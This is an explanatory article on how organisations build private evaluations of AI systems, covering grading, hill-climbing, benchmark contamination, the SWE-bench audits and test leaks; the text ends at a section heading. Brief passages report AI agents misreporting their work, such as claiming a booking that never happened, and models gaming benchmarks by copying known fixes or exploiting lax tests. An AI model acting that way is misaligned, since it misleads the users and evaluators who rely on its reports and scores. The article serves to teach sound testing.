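# Private evaluations: how users build their own tests of AI, and what goes wrong when systems are tuned to them

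## What is a private evaluation?

A private evaluation is an unpublished set of test cases and scoring rules that an organisation or a person builds to find out how well an AI system serves their own goals. Practitioners shorten "evaluation" to "eval". Most of the systems they test run on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. The same model may answer customers for a shop, sort claims for an insurer and write code for a bank. How well it does each job depends on the instructions, data and tools around it, and on what the firm counts as a good result. Husain (2026), in *Hamel's Blog*, describes an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) that cancels orders. Its owner needs to know whether it picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer, and a high score on graduate-level science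 questions does little to show either.

### A shop that answers refund emails

A hypothetical web shop uses an AI assistant to answer emails about refunds. The shop wants the assistant to make the right decision under its refund policy and leave the customer with no need to write again. To test the assistant, the head of customer support picks 100 emails from last year and writes down the right decision for each (pay, refuse, or pass to a colleague). The shop then runs the assistant on all 100 emails, and the assistant handles 70 correctly.

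Each email, together with its criterion of success, is a test case. The 100 emails and their agreed decisions make up a golden set, which is a set of test cases for which domain experts have agreed on the correct or desired outputs. A trace is the full record of one run: the email, the policy page the assistant looked up, its call to the payment system and its reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent's trace may end with "Your flight has been booked" even though the database holds no reservation. Similarly, the shop's assistant could promise money that it never sent.

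Whatever turns an output into a score is a grader, and there are three kinds:

- Program code suits anything with a definite right answer. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject good answers in an unexpected form.
- A person suits questions of judgement, and people's verdicts are the standard for checking the other graders. They are also slow and expensive.
- A language model used as a grader, or LLM judge, suits free text in volumes that nobody could read. Its verdicts can vary from run to run, so somebody has to check them against people's.

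Faults in grading code can change a score substantially. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a public benchmark called CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including that the grader marked "96.12" as wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score was 95%.

The shop uses two graders. Code compares the assistant's decision with the one in the golden set. An LLM judge checks the reply against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The reply must state the decision, give the reason, and explain what happens next. An email counts as handled correctly only if the decision and the reply both pass.

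The test comes close to covering the decision part of the shop's goal, since the person who knows the policy best settled the answers. But it covers only last year's emails, so if the shop has since started selling furniture, the test has no case of a sofa that will not fit through the door. The test cannot directly measure the other half of the goal, because nobody sends these 100 replies to customers, so no customer can write back. The rubric has to serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that one cannot measure directly. It is a reasonable but loose proxy, because a reply can contain the decision, the reason and the next step, and still be so long-winded that the customer writes again to ask whether the money is coming. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) warns that rubrics can put too much weight on superficial items and that some qualities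 are hard or impossible to measure.

It also matters whose goal the test encodes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the traveller a better result. Anthropic considers that the better solution. An airline that wanted its policy followed would presumably count it as a failure, and would be right to, given that goal.

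A 70% pass rate is also not bad in itself. Husain suspects that a test is too easy if everything passes, and thinks that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. Whether the shop can accept that rate depends on what the 30 failures are. Refusing a refund that the policy grants is a more serious failure than passing an easy email to a colleague, which wastes a few minutes.

### Benchmarks, private evaluations and live monitoring

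Several other kinds of measurement have similar names. A public benchmark is a published test for comparing general-purpose models. Husain's examples include MMLU, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and Terminal-Bench, which gives agents complex tasks at the command line. These benchmarks help a buyer shortlist models, but they don't cover the shop's policy, payment system or customers.

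The word "private" causes the most confusion when it describes a secret benchmark run by an outside firm, which is different from a test that users build themselves. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, ranks well-known models on unpublished test sets under the name SEAL Leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an essay on the risks of evaluation by such companies, calls these private leaderboards. The secrecy guards against contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. A session description from the machine-learning conference ICLR calls contamination "impossible by design" when nobody ever releases the benchmark. That slightly overstates the protection, since whoever runs the test must still send the questions to the model, often on its maker's servers. Secrecy also does not make the test a user's own, because Scale AI chose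 the questions and decided what a good answer is.

Live monitoring means logging real emails and replies while the system is in use, and counting complaints and customers who write again. It measures what actually happens, which no prepared test can do. But problems reach customers before the shop learns of them, and live emails have no agreed right answers to grade against. Many firms therefore use both live monitoring and prepared tests. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, combines measurements from live use with CursorBench, a test suite built from its own engineers' working sessions. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor built the suite after public benchmark scores stopped matching how developers received the models. One task in the suite consists of a pasted error report and the word "fix".

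| | Who chooses the cases | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Its publisher | As a rule, anyone | Shortlisting models |
| Secret benchmark | An outside firm | That firm | Ranking models with less risk that they have trained on the answers |
| Private evaluation | Whoever will use the system | The same people | Comparing versions of one's own system before release |
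| Live monitoring | Nobody; customers send what they send | Whoever runs the system | Finding out what happens in real use |

Private evaluations and public benchmarks overlap a little. Cursor built CursorBench for its own use, but it also publishes a leaderboard of models' scores, so the test now partly serves as a benchmark for outsiders.

### Hill-climbing and its two failures

Once the shop has a score, it will want to raise it. Someone reads the traces of the 30 failures and notices that the assistant keeps refusing refunds on opened boxes, even though the policy allows them. She adds a sentence about opened boxes to the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every email, and runs the test again. The score rises to 74, so she keeps the sentence. Her next edit lowers the score to 72, so she undoes that edit. Repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes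 that raise its score is called hill-climbing. The name comes from a search method in computing. In *An Engineer's Guide to AI Code Model Evals*, Osmani explains it with a landscape in which each version of the system is a point and its height is its score.

Besides editing the prompt, the shop can swap the model for another, train it further, or rework the harness, which is all the prompts, tools and program code that make a model into a working system. *Owning the Hill*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, reports that Cursor trained its own Composer models against CursorBench by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score. If that is accurate, Composer's results on CursorBench cannot be compared directly with those of models that never trained against it.

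A change that fixes one kind of email may break another. Anthropic therefore advises teams to keep two kinds of test: hard ones with a low pass rate, which leave room for improvement, and ones the system already passes almost entirely, where any drop suggests that a change has broken something.

After fifty rounds of edits, the score on the 100 emails no longer measures what it did at the start, because the shop has picked every edit by its effect on those emails. The usual precaution is to divide the cases before the tuning begins. Say the shop draws 60 emails at random as its optimisation set, which it may read and tune against freely. It keeps the other 40 out of the tuning as a held-out set, used only to check whether the gains carry over. Suppose 42 of the 70 original successes fall among the 60 and 28 among the 40, so that both sets start at 70%.

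The work might go wrong in two ways. In the first, the prompt fills up with remarks that fit particular emails in the optimisation set, such as what to do about a blue kettle with a missing lid. The assistant ends up passing 57 of the 60, but still only 28 of the 40. In the second, the prompt comes to require a full account of the policy and a list of next steps in every reply. The LLM judge passes nearly all of these replies, and the assistant reaches 54 of the 60 and 36 of the 40, which is 90% on both. But customers skim the long replies, miss the decision and write again more often than before.

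The kettle case is overfitting, because the assistant does better on the emails the shop tuned against but no better on new ones. The long replies are a proxy failure, because the assistant scores higher even on new emails, but the shop wanted something other than a higher score.

The distinction between overfitting and proxy failure matters because the held-out set catches only overfitting. The same graders score both sets, so if the rubric rewards long replies on the 60 emails, it rewards them on the 40 as well. Adding more emails of the same kind would not help. To notice a proxy failure, the shop has to check something outside the test, such as the number of customers who write again. Discussions of AI testing often don't separate the two problems. Chowdhury and Kumar's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, for instance, lists prompt overfitting and metric gaming side by side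 under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. A system can have both problems at once.

### How the practice spread

Software engineers have long written tests for their own programs. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, March 2024) is an influential early guide to testing products built on language models. The main case used by Husain, a consultant, is Lucy, an assistant for estate agents made by the software company Rechat. Editing Lucy's prompts improved it quickly at first, but then progress stalled. Each fix led to a new fault, the prompts grew long and unwieldy, and the team had little more than general impressions to judge Lucy by.

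Husain's answer was to test at three levels, ordered by cost. The cheapest tests are small automatic checks that run every time the code changes. For example, if one property matches a request, the search must return exactly one. Rechat ended up with hundreds of these checks. At the second level, people and language models read traces at regular intervals. The most expensive tests are A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of real users, and he keeps those for major changes. Husain also told readers to build tests for their own problem rather than rely on generic evaluation frameworks. This is one consultant's account of one client, with no comparison team, but others shared the frustration it described. Willison (2024), a software developer who recommended the guide two days later, wrote that he knew he had to get beyond "vibe checks" but had lacked a thorough explanation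 of how.

In November 2025 OpenAI presented the idea to business leaders. It distinguished "frontier evals", which its researchers use to measure models across many fields, from "contextual evals", which are each made for one organisation's product or workflow. It acknowledged that there was no definitive procedure yet for making contextual evals. Anthropic's guide of January 2026 dealt with agents. An agent takes many steps and changes things as it goes, so an early mistake can grow, and a test of only the final message can miss it.

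The phrase "private evals" spread in June 2026, largely through Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. In an interview at the company's Build conference, published as Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), he predicted that "each company will have its own private eval", since developers can raise their scores on any public one. In an essay posted on X the same month, he made such tests part of what he called a "hill climbing machine", in which a firm's own work continually improves its AI. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*, pointed out that this is also an argument for the infrastructure Microsoft sells. By August the idea had reached the opinion pages of the technology press, where Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, presented in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. In September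 Husain tried new Anthropic tooling for its coding agent, Claude Code. One command helps build an evaluation, and another, named "hill-climb", improves an application against it.

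## Why do users build their own tests and keep them secret?

People usually build their own tests because public ones don't cover their tasks. They keep them secret for two other reasons. Model makers may train on a published test or game it, and a good test contains know-how that a firm may not want to share with its rivals or with the company whose model it uses.

### Public tests cover other people's tasks

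The programmer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, argues for home-made tests in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*. He notes that two of the coding benchmarks in the headline table for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro take their problems from programming contests and teaching exercises, and another consists of bug fixes to existing projects. Yang thinks these tasks are a small part of what people want from a coding model. He also notices that people who argue online about which model is best hardly ever mention benchmarks.

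Yang therefore collects his own cases. When a leading model fails at one of his requests, he considers adding the request to his collection, along with a small program that checks the answer. He has usually already worked out what was wrong with the failed answer, so he knows what to check for. For example, he once wanted a program that turns a recording of a terminal session into a series of plain-text frames. The model's version didn't decide when to produce a frame in quite the same way as the tool he was copying. An extra instruction fixed this, but he saved the case without it because he thinks a model shouldn't need it. Nicholas Carlini, whose code Yang builds on, had earlier taken nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with models. Yang estimates that running his collection on a new model costs a few dollars.

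A collection of failures is a skewed sample, though. It contains nothing that models already do well, so it can't show that a new model has got worse at those things. It is also biased against the model its owner was using, which has failed every case at least once, so a rival that is no better overall will tend to score higher. The web shop from the previous section avoids these problems by taking last year's emails as they came, including the easy ones.

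A firm's own test can also help it decide how much to pay. The newsletter MBI Deep Dives reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 69.8% on CursorBench at medium effort, at $8.27 per task, and 72.9% at maximum effort, at $18.02 per task. Whether the extra three points are worth paying about twice as much depends on the work. The newsletter also cites the paper *Test-Time Compute Games*, which shows that a provider can profit from making a model compute for longer even when the answers barely improve. A customer without its own test is unlikely to notice that it is paying more for little improvement.

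None of this requires secrecy, and Yang wants people to publish their collections. He thinks model makers would learn where their models fail at real work, and developers of small open models would get the good data they lack. He imagines a "Wikipedia of Coding Benchmarks" where everyone picks the problems relevant to them. However, published tests tend to run into problems.

### Seen answers and faulty tests

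Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recall an early test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. Twenty problems are a small sample, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the older problems were in the model's training data.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench. A model is given a bug report from a real open-source project and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers vet 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.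 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two separate reasons: models had seen some of the problems, and many of the tests were faulty.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had seen in training. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to draw out details that a model could have learned only in training. All three models produced such details. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the description of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. These examples prove that the models had seen some of the problems, but we can't tell from them how many points the models gained as a result.

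OpenAI found the faulty tests in a separate audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible to solve. Most often, the tests required some detail that the problem never mentioned. One of them looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for more than the description asked, such as a set that covers three bugs when the description covers only one.

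The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems that OpenAI audited. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave room for only about three more points.

Faulty tests also make memorised answers more useful. If a test requires a name that the problem description doesn't state, a programmer has almost no chance of guessing it, but a model that has memorised the original repair can reproduce it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning drew on memorised information about roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

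OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these tasks, a researcher made the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each task. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

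| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Date of audit | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks | About 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of all tasks | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |
| Had models seen the problems? | All three models tested had seen some | Some cases, rarer and milder |

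The top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is higher than the share of sound tasks on either count, so even if the model solved every sound task, at least 8 points of its score (14 on the engineers' count) came from broken ones. This is possible partly because some tests are too lax and accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

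The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. That range doesn't appear to count lax tests. Without them, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, near the top of the range. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. Copying would also work on a secret test if whoever set it up left those records in the folder.

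OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But the problems are public, and anyone can check the examples.

Keeping a test secret stops models from seeing the answers in advance, but it doesn't fix faulty questions and may make them harder to find. Three engineers vetted every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and dozens of bad ones still got through. In the refund test, the head of customer support alone decided all 100 answers. If she misread the policy on opened boxes, outsiders can't catch the mistake because they can't see the test.

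Model makers can also game a benchmark whose questions they have never seen. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type in whatever they like, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The questions keep changing, so memorised answers are not much help. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises the site for favouring large companies. According to Truong and colleagues' account of the complaints, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest result. Models from the leading companies also took part in more of the comparisons and stayed on the site for longer. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, one would have scored highest by chance, and publishing only that score would have made the model look better than it was.

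A private test mostly prevents this, because the model maker never learns the scores and so can't pick the best one. The firm running the test can still fool itself in the same way, by trying 27 prompts and believing the best score.

### Keeping control of a firm's expertise

In his essay of 14 June 2026, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", Microsoft's Satya Nadella gives a different reason for wanting private evaluations. The essay drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*.

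Nadella said in the interview with Latent Space that a model needs only a few samples to pick up what is new about something. Firms that use AI supply such samples all day long, so the makers of a few leading models could, he argues, absorb the expertise of whole industries and sell it back to everyone as a commodity. He compares this to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions while the GDP figures still looked fine. He thinks no society would put up with it for long.

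His remedy is for each firm to own what it uses to improve its AI, including its private evaluations, its records of work and the environments in which it trains models. To test whether a firm has managed this, he proposes asking if it can "switch out a 'generalist' model without losing the 'company veteran' expertise".

If the refund shop moves to another company's model, it can reuse the 100 emails, the agreed decisions and the rubric unchanged. The first run might score 61 instead of 70, because the prompt is full of sentences that made up for the old model's habits. Someone then edits the prompt until the score recovers. Nadella described much the same test to Latent Space, saying that whether a firm is in control depends on whether it can switch from model A to model B and improve again. To rebuild, the shop needs to be able to recognise a well-handled refund, and the evaluation lets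 it do that.

Switching models gets harder the more a firm has trained its current one on its own data. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, the interviewer suggested that the deep customisation Microsoft was offering is possible only with Microsoft's own MAI models, and Nadella agreed. A firm that customises a model this way can still use its test on another company's model, but it would presumably have to repeat the training.

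As Waters pointed out, Microsoft sells the infrastructure that this advice calls for. *Satya's Convenient Truth*, a newsletter essay, makes the same point but concludes that Nadella is probably right. A firm that builds its work around one model is in trouble if the maker raises the price or withdraws the model, and the essay gives the sudden loss of access to Fable 5 as an example. One reader objected that if any model can be swapped for another, so can the platform around it, and the advantage goes back to whoever has the best model.

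Nadella again urged firms to create private evaluations and to put a hard boundary around what they learn in a second essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", published in July. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reported that several executives and investors had raised similar worries within a few weeks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as MBI Deep Dives' *Defending the Enterprise Castle from the Model Layer* observes, the heads of business-software companies all have businesses to defend against OpenAI and Anthropic.

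The claim that an evaluation gives a firm a lasting advantage is the weakest part of the case. Nadella told Stratechery that private evaluations may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates, but in the same answer he said that each day's failures should keep changing them. If so, last year's version soon loses its value, and the lasting asset is the people who can keep the test up to date. The advantage also depends on how rare the knowledge in the test is. A test built from an insurer's twenty years of disputed claims would be much harder to copy than a decent refund test, which any competent shop could write within a week or two.

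The most concrete success in the debate comes from Fin, a customer-service AI company formerly called Intercom. Fin replaced a rented model with one it had trained on its own data. MBI Deep Dives quotes its announcement that the share of conversations resolved for one large customer rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Fin was reporting on its own product, and the training data may explain more of the gain than any evaluation does.

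Andy Hall, who teaches at Stanford's business school, extends the argument from firms to citizens. In *Teaching the New Loop* he argues that voters, politicians and universities also need to be able to change models without losing what they have built. In his view, someone who asks an AI how to vote and has no way to measure the advice has handed power to whoever owns the model. He quotes James Madison, who wrote in 1822 that a people who mean to govern themselves must arm themselves with knowledge. Hall's students have built tests of how well models give voting advice and how readily they flatter people in political arguments.

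In Hall's version, "private" is closer to "personal". A citizen has no competitors and no trade secret to protect, and a published test of voting advice would help other voters too. The only good reason to hide it would be to stop model makers from training on it. A citizen also gains less leverage from testing than a firm does. If she finds that a model's advice is slanted, she can switch to another model, but she can't retrain the slanted one or negotiate with its maker.

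### How private tests leak

A secret test still reaches the model's maker whenever the model runs on the maker's servers. The refund shop sends its 100 emails to those servers every time it edits the prompt. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A server can log every word of a test, whereas SAT candidates forget most of the questions and tell few people about the rest.

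The emails alone don't reveal the correct decisions, which the shop keeps to itself. Using an LLM judge is a more serious leak, because grading a reply requires the rubric and, for many tasks, the right answer. If the judge comes from the same company as the assistant, that company receives both the questions and much of the answer key.

The contract determines what the company may do with them. Under their standard terms in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on what business customers sent through their programming interfaces unless the customer agreed. They could train on conversations in their consumer chat apps unless the user opted out. So an employee who pastes ten test emails into a personal chat account may be letting the company train on them, under quite different terms from the ones the shop signed. Terms also change, so a firm should read the current ones for each kind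 of account it uses.

A promise not to keep data is also hard to check from outside. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) doubt that anyone could verify the "zero data retention" that some developers offer certain customers. The makers of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI therefore split their unpublished puzzles. They test commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which they accept might leak, and keep another set off the model companies' servers. A firm can avoid the problem by running a model on its own computers, but only if the developer has released the model for download.

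For a small shop, deliberate theft seems unlikely. A model maker has little use for 100 refund emails, and a lot to lose if a customer catches it breaking a contract. Carelessness is the bigger risk. A freelancer who writes test cases for the shop may write training examples for a model maker next month, and may reuse ideas from one job in the other. An engineer who reports a bug may attach the trace, which contains the test email and everything the assistant did with it. The shop can also spoil the test itself if it later trains a model on last year's emails and forgets that the 100 test emails are among them.

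Whoever pays for a test may also get to see it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched FrontierMath in late 2024 as a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. In January 2025 a dispute broke out because OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who contributed had not known this. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a further set. Outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI kept the agreement.

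How much a leak matters depends on why the firm wanted secrecy. If it wants an accurate score, a leaked case does harm only once someone trains or tunes a system on it, and the firm can replace that case with a new one. If it wants to protect its know-how, the damage is done as soon as a rival reads the rubric.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside the shop can check the refund test, which is fine as long as the shop only uses it to choose between two prompts. Secrecy becomes a problem when other people have to rely on the score. If a software company said its assistant gets 94% on an internal refund test, the shop couldn't tell whether the test was hard, fair or even about refunds.

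Bansal and Maini examine a version of this problem in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. Scale AI sells training data to companies that it ranks using secret tests. This gives it an incentive to choose questions that suit its clients, whether or not it does so. Bansal and Maini suggest that such firms publicly disclose their financial interests and separate the two businesses internally, as banks do.

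Bansal and Maini also argue that a ranking can be biased even when everyone acts in good faith, because the people who write the training data may also do the judging. They illustrated this with a simulation in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for two companies' human experts. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude judged the results. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 489 times to 314. GPT-4o was almost evenly split, choosing the copy trained on its own answers 407 times and the other copy 396 times.

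Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of about 13% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude, but both percentages come from the same gap of 93 votes between the judges, divided by different totals. The difference between the percentages therefore doesn't reflect how the two models judge, as Bansal and Maini suggest it may. The experiment shows that each judge rated its own student model higher than the other judge did, but it can't show which judge was biased. Claude's student may really have been better, with GPT-4o underrating it, or the two students may have been equal, with Claude favouring its own. Human experts might also judge differently from either model.

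As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose hiding a test's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) and publishing its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so). The College Board does roughly this with the SAT. It keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards institute NIST does something similar when it tests face-recognition software on images that the vendors never see.

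The software company with the 94% score could do the same. Without revealing any of the emails in its test, it could tell the shop how many there are, where they came from, who determined the correct decisions, and how often its LLM judge agrees with a person. The shop would still have to trust the company, but it could ask much better questions.

Truong and colleagues support the hidden half of their proposal with economic theory. In a model by Ederer and colleagues (2018), an employer rewards two kinds of work but doesn't reveal how much each counts. A worker who knew the weights would concentrate on whatever paid best. Hiding them makes him spread his effort and can leave the employer better off than any fully open scheme would. The result holds when the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which work comes easily to him. A model maker probably knows more than its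 testers about which tasks are easy for its model, but whether the maker dislikes risk is unknown.

Publishing a test's design can itself help someone cheat. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. The engineers could write it because they knew the test procedure in detail. Bucknall and colleagues therefore think testers sometimes have good reason to hide their methods as well as their questions. This seems a fair objection where the maker of a system has a strong motive to cheat, as Volkswagen did, but it matters less for a refund assistant.

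Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which the tester and the model's owner each need something that the other wants to hide. The tester wants to keep the test cases secret, but the owner may want to watch the testing to make sure that nobody misuses the access. The tester also needs to know at least which version of the model is running, while the owner wants to hide how it works. The shop needs to know the version too, because if the maker changes the model without changing its name, last month's score will be for a different system. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how it works.

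Cryptographers have designed ways to audit a model without exposing it, but the designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the model's owner see the whole audit. They knew of no way to prove that a company is not logging what testers send. Secure areas on computer chips might one day protect both sides, but the demonstration they describe still revealed the model's architecture to the tester. They also suggest a neutral go-between who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. AI companies may resist giving an outsider that much access. A shop can have its refund test checked more easily, by asking an accountant or a consultant to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the 100 emails.

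## How do domain experts and AI build a test together?

Practitioners usually start with error analysis, in which they read real outputs, note what is wrong with them and sort the notes into types of failure. Without reading any replies, the refund shop would probably write a rubric that checks for politeness and correct spelling, which current models rarely get wrong, and misses the mistakes its assistant does make. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, error analysis has been a key part of machine learning for decades. Husain (2026), in *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, considers an evaluation tool not worth using unless it puts reading the data at the centre.

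The most detailed instructions are in *AI Evals*, a guide by Husain and Shreya Shankar, whose course on the subject has taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. They describe their advice as strong opinions that hold in most cases. They spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects, but they don't compare these projects with those of teams that work differently.

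### Stating the purpose and collecting traces

OpenAI recommends that a small team of technical people and domain experts first write down in plain words what the system is for, such as "Convert qualified inbound emails into scheduled demos while staying on brand". The team then lists the decisions the system will face and describes what success looks like and what to avoid for each one. OpenAI doesn't want engineers to judge on their own what serves customers best.

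The refund shop might write "Apply the refund policy correctly and leave the customer with no need to write again". For each email, the assistant has to find the right order, decide whether the policy allows a refund, carry out the decision and explain it. A model can draft this list of steps from the policy document. The head of customer support has to decide whatever the document leaves open, such as whether to refund a loyal customer whose claim arrives a day late.

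Next the shop needs traces. It hasn't launched the assistant yet, so an engineer runs an early version on 80 of last year's emails, drawn at random.

A firm with a live product has more ways to choose traces. It can pick them at random, from clusters of similar content, for extreme values such as unusual length, because a model flagged them as likely failures, or because users complained. Husain and Shankar point out that complaints miss the problems users don't report, and that a flagging model favours the kinds of failure it can already detect. They advise including some random traces in every batch.

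An AI agent can also group the traces and pick a varied sample, which should turn up more kinds of failure per hour of reading. However, a varied sample can't show how common each failure is. If furniture emails make up 2% of the shop's emails but 15% of the sample, failures on them will look far more common than they are.

### Reading the traces and counting the failures

The head of customer support reads the 80 traces and writes a short note on each one that has a problem. *AI Evals* suggests that beginners note only the first thing that goes wrong, because early errors cause later ones. If the assistant opens the wrong order, everything it then tells the customer about that order will be wrong too.

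She describes what went wrong for the customer and leaves the cause for later. One of her notes reads "refused, policy says pay". The assistant may have miscounted the days or misjudged an opened box, but she doesn't try to find out yet. Husain and Shankar have found that people who put off diagnosing causes write better notes and read more traces. She also records problems that aren't the model's fault, such as replies with no return label because nobody has given the assistant access to the labels.

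Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized firms give a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the final say on quality. This avoids long disputes and keeps the verdicts consistent, but the expert's mistakes go straight into the test. Other people can still help with the reading. Husain often finds faults in fields he doesn't know, such as when a chatbot misinterprets the short, broken-up messages people send by text. He and Shankar advise against hiring an outside firm to do the reading, because the people who build the product would then learn much less about how it fails.

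AI can help at this stage by building a good interface for reading the traces. Husain and Shankar (2026) published free instructions for having a coding agent do this in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*. For the shop, the interface would show each email in its normal format, with the order and the relevant policy beside it and a keyboard shortcut for moving to the next one. The instructions also cover choosing traces, sorting notes, inventing test cases and drafting prompts for LLM judges.

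The agent shouldn't suggest failures too early, though. *AI Evals* recommends that the expert first annotate at least 30 traces alone, because a model's guesses can bias her judgement. The agent then searches the remaining traces for problems like the ones she noted, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion. She can stop when new traces reveal no new types of failure. The guide recommends reading at least 100 traces, and OpenAI recommends 50 to 100, so the shop's 80 is within OpenAI's range but below the guide's minimum.

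A model can then propose groups for the notes, but the groups need to be useful for fixing things. It might put "never says when the money will arrive" and "signs off as 'Your name here'" together under "poor communication", although the remedies have nothing in common. The head of customer support separates them and ends up with this (invented) table:

| First problem in the trace | Traces (of 80) | What the shop does | Grader |
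|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund that the policy grants | 9 | Tests for it | Code |
| Reply leaves out the decision, the reason or the next step | 8 | Tests for it | LLM judge |
| Passes an easy email to a colleague | 6 | Tests for it | Code |
| Offers no return label | 5 | Gives the assistant access to labels | None |
| Signs off as "Your name here" | 4 | Adds a sentence to the prompt | None |
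| Promises a refund and never sends it | 2 | Tests for it | Code |
| No problem | 46 | Nothing | None |

Each trace counts only once, so the table understates problems that tend to come late in a trace. Some of the nine customers with a wrong refusal may also have received an unclear reply. To find out, the shop has to fix the refusals and read a new batch.

### Choosing which failures deserve a test

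Some failures need a fix but not a test. The assistant signed off as "Your name here" because nobody had told it what name to use. Husain and Shankar say many teams discover their model is breaking rules it was never given, and advise fixing such gaps before building any test. The missing return labels require a change to the software.

The rest depends on how much harm a failure does, how often it happens and how much work it takes to test for. In only two of the 80 traces, the assistant promised money that it never sent, but those customers will be angry, and a few lines of code can check the payment system. An LLM judge takes much more work because someone has to check its verdicts against a person's. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 examples with an expert's verdict for each type of failure. If possible, at least 60 of these should be failures, half for refining the judge and half for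 a final check.

The shop found incomplete replies in 8 of 80 traces, or 10%. At that rate, the head of customer support would have to read about 600 random traces to collect 60 failures. An agent can shorten the search by looking for likely failures, but she still has to judge them. The effort is only worthwhile for a failure the shop expects to keep working on.

A model can rank the failures by count and estimate how much work each test would take to build. The shop has to decide how much harm each failure does, because a trace doesn't show whether the customer ignored the failure or went to a competitor.

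### Writing the cases

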